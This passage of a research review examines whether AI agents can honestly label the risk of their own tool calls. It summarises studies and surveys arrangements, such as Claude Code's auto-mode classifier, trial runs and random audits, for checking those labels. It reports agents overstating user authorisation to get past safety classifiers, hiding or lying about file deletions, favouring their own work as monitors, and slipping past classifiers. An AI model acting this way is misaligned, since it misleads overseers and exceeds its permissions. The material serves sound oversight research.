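The closest follow-up on more recent models is *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers varied 157 records of agents at work to make 1,249 scenarios. In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original and an intensive-care monitor in a variant. Each scenario stops at the decision, and the model writes its next thought and action. A panel of three models then judges whether the tested model recognised the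 risk in its thought and whether its action was safe.

In some scenarios, the agent can safely do what the user asked. In others, carrying out the request would itself cause harm, so the agent should ask, refuse or suggest something else. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases in the first group and 27% to 40% in the second. The other general-purpose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 12% to 22% of cases in the first group and 58% to 83% in the second.

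The leading models generally acted more safely when their written reasoning treated the risk as a concern. But a small older model, Llama 3.1 8B, still acted unsafely about half the time after describing the likely harm. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of agents that use risky third-party add-ons, also has a category for agents that report a risk and carry on anyway. In AURA-Eval, however, the most common unsafe sequence was for the model to notice nothing wrong and do as the user asked, and such a model would have no reason to label its action high-risk.

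The gap between knowledge and action has probably narrowed for the strongest models. In AURA-Eval, where all the models faced the same scenarios, the leading ones did much better than the rest, but a large gap remains. They acted safely 60% to 73% of the time, even in the harder scenarios. The judging was also imperfect. In one check, the panel's method agreed with human reviewers on about 79% of judgements about safety, but on only 68% of those about whether the model had recognised the risk. Tang and colleagues found a much lower safe-action rate of 13%, but the two tests are not comparable because their scenarios and pass marks differ.

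One result is directly relevant to risk labels that determine whether a person reviews an action. When the researchers removed the chance for a person to intervene before an action took effect, the models switched from safe to unsafe behaviour in 45 of 86 cases. In one scenario, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent it once the user had authorised the transfer in advance and become unavailable. Some users would consider that following instructions. Even so, an agent that relies on asking for confirmation may have few other safeguards when nobody is there to answer.

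Anthropic has tested newer models for a related bias. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company checked whether models rated a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 changed their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. However, the test used an explicit statement of authorship, which also had little effect on the models Khullar and colleagues tested, so it provides little evidence about how the newer models rate actions they have just taken.

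Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of real use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A model that overstates its permission gives the reviewer false information, which goes beyond choosing a generous label.

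### Confidence in the result

An agent that expects its work to succeed has less reason to call a step risky. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent using the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its patches worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% on average and 22% of its patches worked, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and 27% worked.

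*Act or Escalate?* (2026) explains why such errors matter for an agent that can ask a person for help. It assigns one penalty to a wrong decision and another to a request for help, so the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a wrong decision. If the penalty for a wrong decision is twice the penalty for asking, that threshold is 50%. An agent that estimates its chance of failure at 27%, as GPT-5.2-Codex did on average, goes ahead, but at the true rate of 65% it should have asked. Some models instead underestimate themselves and ask for help with decisions they could have handled.

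In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence was also consistently higher than their success rate, but it was still useful for ranking cases. The German banks' models also ranked well but underestimated risk overall. A company can use such scores if it has enough past results to correct them. It can do much less with a one-word label, because if an agent ranks its commands perfectly but labels all of them LOW, the reviewer never sees the ranking.

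Favouritism cannot explain all of this overconfidence, because both GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were overconfident about every model's patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for other models' patches, while Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own. Asking the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced the share of failed patches that they gave at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the request lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so it did not make the model better at telling them apart.

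These results also cast doubt on how well the AUROC of 0.99 generalizes. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, even a separate reviewing agent scored only 0.51 to 0.58 with the ordinary prompt, barely better than chance. The tasks were harder, typically requiring patches of about 100 lines across four files. A reader commenting on Khullar and colleagues' blog post, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, asked whether their tasks were unusually easy or the ratings carried little information. Starting a new conversation can remove a model's bias towards its own work, but the model may still be unable to judge that work.

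### What the agent cannot foresee

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The first part runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile lists under "clean", which might delete a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code with its entire history in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Shall We Approve?* to show that nobody can label the command correctly from its text, however honest or careful they are.

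They tested the problem with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version. Both versions had the same request, command and file names, but in the dangerous one the program that the command ran also destroyed a file. One model acted as the agent and a different model decided whether each command could run, so the judge was not reviewing its own work. The table shows how the outcome depended on what the judge knew.

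| What the judge had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, every command runs | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the judge saw only the conversation, it prevented much of the harm by treating nearly everything as suspicious. Asking a model to read the files and predict the effects reduced the harm further, but only the trial run helped the judge recognise the harmless cases. The researchers designed the tasks to hide the harm, so ordinary commands should be easier to judge. But an agent that labels its own command has, at best, the information in the second or third row of the table.

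If the agent hasn't read the Makefile, the accurate OpenHands label for `make clean && make` is UNKNOWN. Using that label consistently would interrupt the user at almost every build, replacing under-classification with over-classification.

Accidents in real use show the same failure to recognise risk. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and lied about it in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. The reports can't show how often agents misjudge risk, because they leave out cases where an agent spotted a danger and asked first. But they suggest that many agents misjudge an action even after it has run, when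 they could in principle check the result.

A simple rule would have caught some of these cases. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's whole home folder, because an unescaped tilde stands for that folder on the command line. The agent misunderstood the command, but a rule requiring the user to approve every deletion would have stopped the deletion. Such rules work only when the type of command shows the danger, so they don't help when an ordinary command runs somebody else's code.

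### From the experiments to the label field

None of these experiments tested the label in a working product. Khullar and colleagues' third version, in which the model writes an action and rates it in one reply, is the closest match to OpenHands' risk field, and it gave the lowest AUROC of the three. The second version, with the question in a later message, is more like a company asking an agent afterwards whether it did anything risky.

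Several differences could make real labels more or less accurate than the experiments suggest. OpenHands gives the model examples for each level, which leaves less room for lenient ratings than a scale out of 10. A high rating in the experiments did not delay or stop anything, so the experiments do not reflect the training pressure towards low labels described in the last section. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, whereas a working agent may have spent hours on a plan before it labels a step. They also took the actions for their third version from models that had not been asked for a rating, which they say may have made the bias look smaller than it is.

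The order of the label and the command may matter too. If the label comes second, the model has already committed to the command when it rates it. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, estimates made before an agent started work separated success from failure slightly better than those made after it had finished, for all three models. The differences were too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks, and a model that reasons before it writes the call may have already settled on the command even if the label comes first. Still, a developer could easily test whether putting the label first changes the rating.

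A developer can also measure bias and ignorance separately. Suppose an agent labelled 60 of 100 tool calls that turned out to be dangerous as HIGH. The developer gives the same calls to the same model in a new conversation, with everything the agent knew at the time, and the model labels 75 HIGH. When the developer adds the effects of a trial run, it labels 95 HIGH. Of the 40 calls the agent missed, 15 are then due to bias about its own actions, 20 to ignorance of the effects, and five to poor judgement that neither change corrects. The sample also needs harmless calls, since a model that labels everything HIGH would score 100. The new conversation must also include the facts that made an action acceptable, such as the user's permission to delete a folder, or the second rating will be stricter only because the model knows less.

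## Arrangements that check or limit self-assigned tiers

A company cannot yet count on an agent's risk labels, but seven arrangements can limit the consequences of a wrong label. Each one misses some wrong labels, so a company that gives agents a lot of freedom will probably need several.

### Labels that can only raise the tier

Under a raise-only rule, something other than the agent sets an action's starting tier, and the agent may raise that tier but never lower it. Suppose a company's rules put file deletions in the high tier and file moves in the low one. If the agent labels a deletion LOW, the user still has to approve it. If the agent labels a move HIGH because it noticed the move would overwrite a colleague's work, the user has to approve that too.

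The rule removes the reward for falsely labelling an action low-risk when it starts in the high tier. It also catches dangerous actions that start in the low tier, as long as the agent recognises and reports the danger.

OpenHands combines its analysers in this way and uses the highest rating rather than an average, because the analysers examine the same input and are likely to make related mistakes. By default, however, it discards UNKNOWN ratings if any analyser returns a definite level. If an agent honestly labels `make clean && make` UNKNOWN and a pattern check rates it LOW, the combined rating is therefore LOW. Developers can change a setting so that a single UNKNOWN prompts the user.

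*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) applies the same idea to an agent's permissions. Each tool has a fixed risk score. A model combines the scores of the tools a task needs and estimates its own uncertainty. If either the combined score or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a human security officer reviews the request, so low uncertainty can't prevent a review that the combined score requires.

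The main drawback is over-classification, and its extent depends heavily on the model. *Act or Escalate?* gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. It estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half of its decisions to a person, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Switching between the two could change a company's number of raised labels severalfold, even if its rules stayed the same.

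Training can correct this. After training on worked examples that weighed the consequences of an error against those of asking, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not practised. But it was right only about 84% of the time when the prompt did not include an accuracy figure, which an agent labelling a shell command rarely has.

### Floors by type of action

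A raise-only rule needs a starting tier, and the simplest is a floor based on the type of action. This floor applies regardless of what the agent believes. If an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, a rule that all database deletions need approval still stops the command.

Claude Code limits which checks its permission modes can skip. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves tools that the user has set to "ask", and rules that forbid a tool apply even in the mode that skips other checks. Claude Code also asks before deleting certain critical folders, although users can turn that prompt off in the mode that skips checks.

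Fixed rules can express only simple conditions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers write for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads as instructions. An automatic classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human reviewers' labels suggest the true share is much lower. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a website, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains.

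A rule that exists only as an instruction is weaker than one that software enforces. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that turns a rule such as "never write to files under config/prod/" into a limit enforced by software outside the model. The paper compares it with Claude Code, which had a cautious developer's preferences as written instructions. A judge model found that four of 11 changes to a program needed the developer's attention. Hedwig raised all four and two others, while Claude Code raised two of the four. The test is tiny, but Claude Code's instructions explicitly required it to raise the two changes it missed.

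People also remove floors that interrupt them too often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad. Like the output floor in banking, a floor limits how low a label can go but doesn't make the labels above it more accurate.

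### An independent classifier: Claude Code's auto mode

An independent classifier takes the decision away from both the agent and the user. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, is the best-documented example. In August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans.

A separate model, the classifier, allows or blocks each shell command, web request, use of an outside tool, and change on the computer outside the project folder. Tools that only read or search run at once without this check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control.

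The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

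The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second stage runs only if the first stage's answer is to block, and it rereads the same material and reasons about it.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of overeagerness | 6.6% | 17% |
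| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At the company with 50 dangerous plans among 1,000, the first stage alone would stop about 81 harmless plans and miss three dangerous ones. Adding the second stage would make the system bearable to use, because it would stop only about four harmless plans, but it would miss eight or nine dangerous ones. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample, which they weren't, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

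In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In effect, the classifier put the action in the right tier but misjudged whether it met that tier's requirements.

### Auto mode against people

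Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, users accepted 93% of manual prompts, and by August they accepted 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts, since most commands are harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

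Data from real use suggest the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

An outside test was much less favourable. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as restarting a service or cleaning up old branches of a project. The researchers varied how vague the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those (81%) through. The published rates imply that the classifier examined and allowed 64 of the 115, while the other 51 never reached it because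 auto mode allows that kind of action without a check.

The tests measure different abilities. The classifier blocks most plainly dangerous commands but does far worse at determining how much a vague request permits, which is also where Anthropic found the classifier's misses.

### Running the command before approving it

The 102 paired tasks described in the last section come from an October 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues tested their own system, Caper. Caper first saves a copy of the workspace. It then runs the agent's shell command in a sealed environment without internet access and records which files change, which protected files the command reads and which connections it attempts. A separate model reads a short report of these effects along with the user's request and the conversation. If this model approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and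 tells the agent why, so the agent can try something safer.

The study compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tests. The first contained 682 realistic requests that cause harm, such as leaking a password, if the agent carries them out naively. The second was the 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a program that destroys a file. The table shows some of the results.

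| System | Risky requests that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The agent sees its own changes and can undo them | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
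| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode row should be read with care because the researchers ran Anthropic's rules with an OpenAI model as the classifier. The comparison with Caper inside Claude Code is still fair, since both used the same agent and judging model, and the difference in results came from what the judge could see.

Caper added about half a second to each command it allowed and a second and a half to each one it blocked, plus about three seconds for the judge to decide. The average risky request cost 1.9 cents to process, compared with 0.6 cents without approval. On the risky requests, the agent declined or paused more often with Caper, so it safely completed 48.6% of tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval.

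The method has limits that better engineering may not remove. Caper can restore files but can't recall an email, so it must isolate the trial run from the outside world, and it can only partly test an action whose purpose is outside contact. It also needs a capable judge. With a weaker model as judge, the effects report cut false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Neither set of tests included an attacker who had studied Caper.

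### If a classifier can set the tier, why ask the agent?

One objection to a raise-only rule is that it is circular. To know when an agent's label is too low, the company needs another judge of risk. If that judge is good enough to overrule the agent, the company could let it set every tier instead, and if it isn't, it is a poor check on the agent.

The usual argument for counting an agent's own label is that the agent knows things the classifier can't see. The agent should only be allowed to raise a tier, because if it could lower one, it could use the same private knowledge to mislead the classifier. This argument assumes that the agent has useful private knowledge and will use it to raise labels.

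The best case for asking an agent to rate its own risk is that it has read things the classifier hasn't. Auto mode's classifier never receives tool results, and Anthropic accepts the drawback. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it, but the agent may know. A one-word HIGH would pass that doubt to the classifier without any argument for leniency, so Anthropic would keep the protection it gained by removing the agent's explanations.

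The company could instead give the classifier more information. When Wu and colleagues gave their judge the command and its observed effects, without the conversation, only 1.0% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm and the judge blocked none of their harmless counterparts. The agent's own reading could have improved these results very little. However, those tasks involved damage to files, which a trial run shows directly, whereas it wouldn't show that a customer had withdrawn consent to receive a message.

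The agent might also have access to its own internal states, such as an unstated doubt, but the evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in earlier research. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable. A company shouldn't design a safeguard that depends on it.

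The second claim, that agents will speak up, is only partly true. In the most common unsafe sequence in AURA-Eval, the model noticed nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues' table includes a system that shows agents their own changes. In the 102 hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid something in 66, and three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. So even when agents were shown their changes, they undid something only about two-thirds of the time.

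The most important measure is how many dangerous actions the agent flags that the classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment with human testers, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Adding the testers' judgment would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The agent may do better because it has read more than the testers had. A developer can find out by recording the agent's labels for a month and counting the cases that only the agent marked high.

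Labels that raise a plan's risk tier also use up reviewers' attention. Suppose a classifier sends the staff 40 of the 50 dangerous plans and four harmless ones. The agent's labels then add eight of the ten missed plans, along with about 95 harmless ones. The queue grows from 44 plans to about 147, and the number of dangerous plans in it rises from 40 to 48. If the longer queue makes the staff more than one-sixth less likely to spot a dangerous plan, they will catch fewer dangerous plans than they would have without the agent's labels. Anthropic's testers became about 70% less likely to catch a dangerous command after 50 prompts.

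So the agent's label is worth having, but only where the agent has read something the classifier hasn't. A raised label should first trigger a closer automatic check, such as a trial run, and go to a person only if that check doesn't settle the matter.

### Random audits of the low tier

The arrangements described so far apply to individual actions. By auditing the low tier, the company can estimate how often those arrangements fail. The audit has to be random because cases chosen on suspicion would not give a reliable overall rate. Tax agencies need random samples for the same reason.

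Suppose a share q of low labels is wrong. One randomly chosen label is right with probability 1 − q, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label, the company needs that second probability to be no more than 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

In the example where the agent hid half of the 50 dangerous plans, about 2.6% of the low labels were wrong, so the company needs about 115 checks. When the share of wrong low labels, q, is small, the number of checks needed is close to 3 divided by q.

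| Share of low labels that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2.6% | about 115 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 0.4% row is the earlier case of an agent that hides half of its irreversible tool calls.

An audit that finds no errors can still leave many dangerous plans undetected. If the company checks 115 low labels and finds none wrong, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 2.6% of low labels are wrong. But at this company, 2.6% is 25 plans a day, half of all the dangerous ones. To be equally confident that the agent hides no more than five of the 50 dangerous plans, the company needs about 570 checks with no errors.

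The number of checks needed to detect a given error rate barely depends on how many labels there are. A company with 100,000 low labels a day can detect a 2.6% error rate with the same 115 checks, which might be a week's work for one person. But deterrence depends on the share of labels the company audits, so the 10% rate in the earlier worked example would mean 10,000 checks a day.

The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every wrong label they see. If they recognise half, the company needs about 230 checks instead of 115. If they are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were at the prompt, it needs about 860. Many wrong labels look right from the command alone, so an auditor with time to read the surrounding code should do much better, and the results of a trial run would help further.

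An audit done after actions have run cannot prevent a database from being deleted, however large the sample. A company can instead draw its sample before the actions run and hold the sampled actions until someone has checked them, though this delays some harmless work.

### Written reasons that someone can check

An auditor can do little to test a label that comes without a reason. If the agent that deletes the 2024 reports also writes "MEDIUM, because the reports can be exported again", the auditor can check whether the source data still exists. Written reasons are therefore most useful for catching honest mistakes, where the label follows from a false belief. An agent that thinks a live database is a test copy will probably say so, and a person or a script can compare that claim with the company's list of live databases.

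An agent can write a reason with almost no effort, but the reason is useful only if somebody reads it, just as the EU AI Act's exemption assessments will be useful only if an authority asks for them. A plausible reason may also persuade a reviewer to approve a bad action, which is why auto mode hides the agent's reasons from its classifier. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, shows the user a one-sentence justification when it asks to leave its sandbox.

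The two choices are compatible if the classifier decides from the request and the command, while the agent's reason goes into the record for auditors. The reason is most useful there if it names a fact that someone can verify, such as "a backup from this morning exists". Hedwig also keeps a record for later review. At the end of a session, it lists the check-ins that its rules triggered separately from those the model started itself, so a developer can see whether the model ever raises anything the rules don't.

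### Reviewing the whole plan

None of the arrangements so far reliably catches an agent that splits a $50,000 payment into fifty steps, each accurately described and harmless-looking, but a person who reads the whole plan sees the total.

People seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste or design, so the 39% is better evidence of engagement than of vigilance. Developers also prefer this kind of review. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced programmers, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. The same paper cites a 48-person study in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

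Agents already bring some decisions to the user. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, Anthropic found that 35% of the agent's own stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

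Reviewing a plan takes more effort than approving or rejecting one command. The agent's plan may be incomplete, and its work may drift from what the user approved. Hedwig asks its model to report when it departs from the plan, but this is also self-reporting. For payments, the company could have software record the approved supplier and total and block any transfer that goes to someone else or exceeds the total, but few other plans can be checked against just two values.

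Auto mode includes a partial substitute that needs no written plan. When the agent joins commands together, the classifier treats them as a single action, and it also reads the earlier tool calls in the session. It checks when an agent hands work to a second agent, because the second agent's classifier would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as the user's, and the task would look authorised. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did and attaches a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

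Even a complete and honest plan can't reveal effects the agent doesn't know about, such as deletions by a Makefile it hasn't read, so a company that approves the plan still has to test the command.
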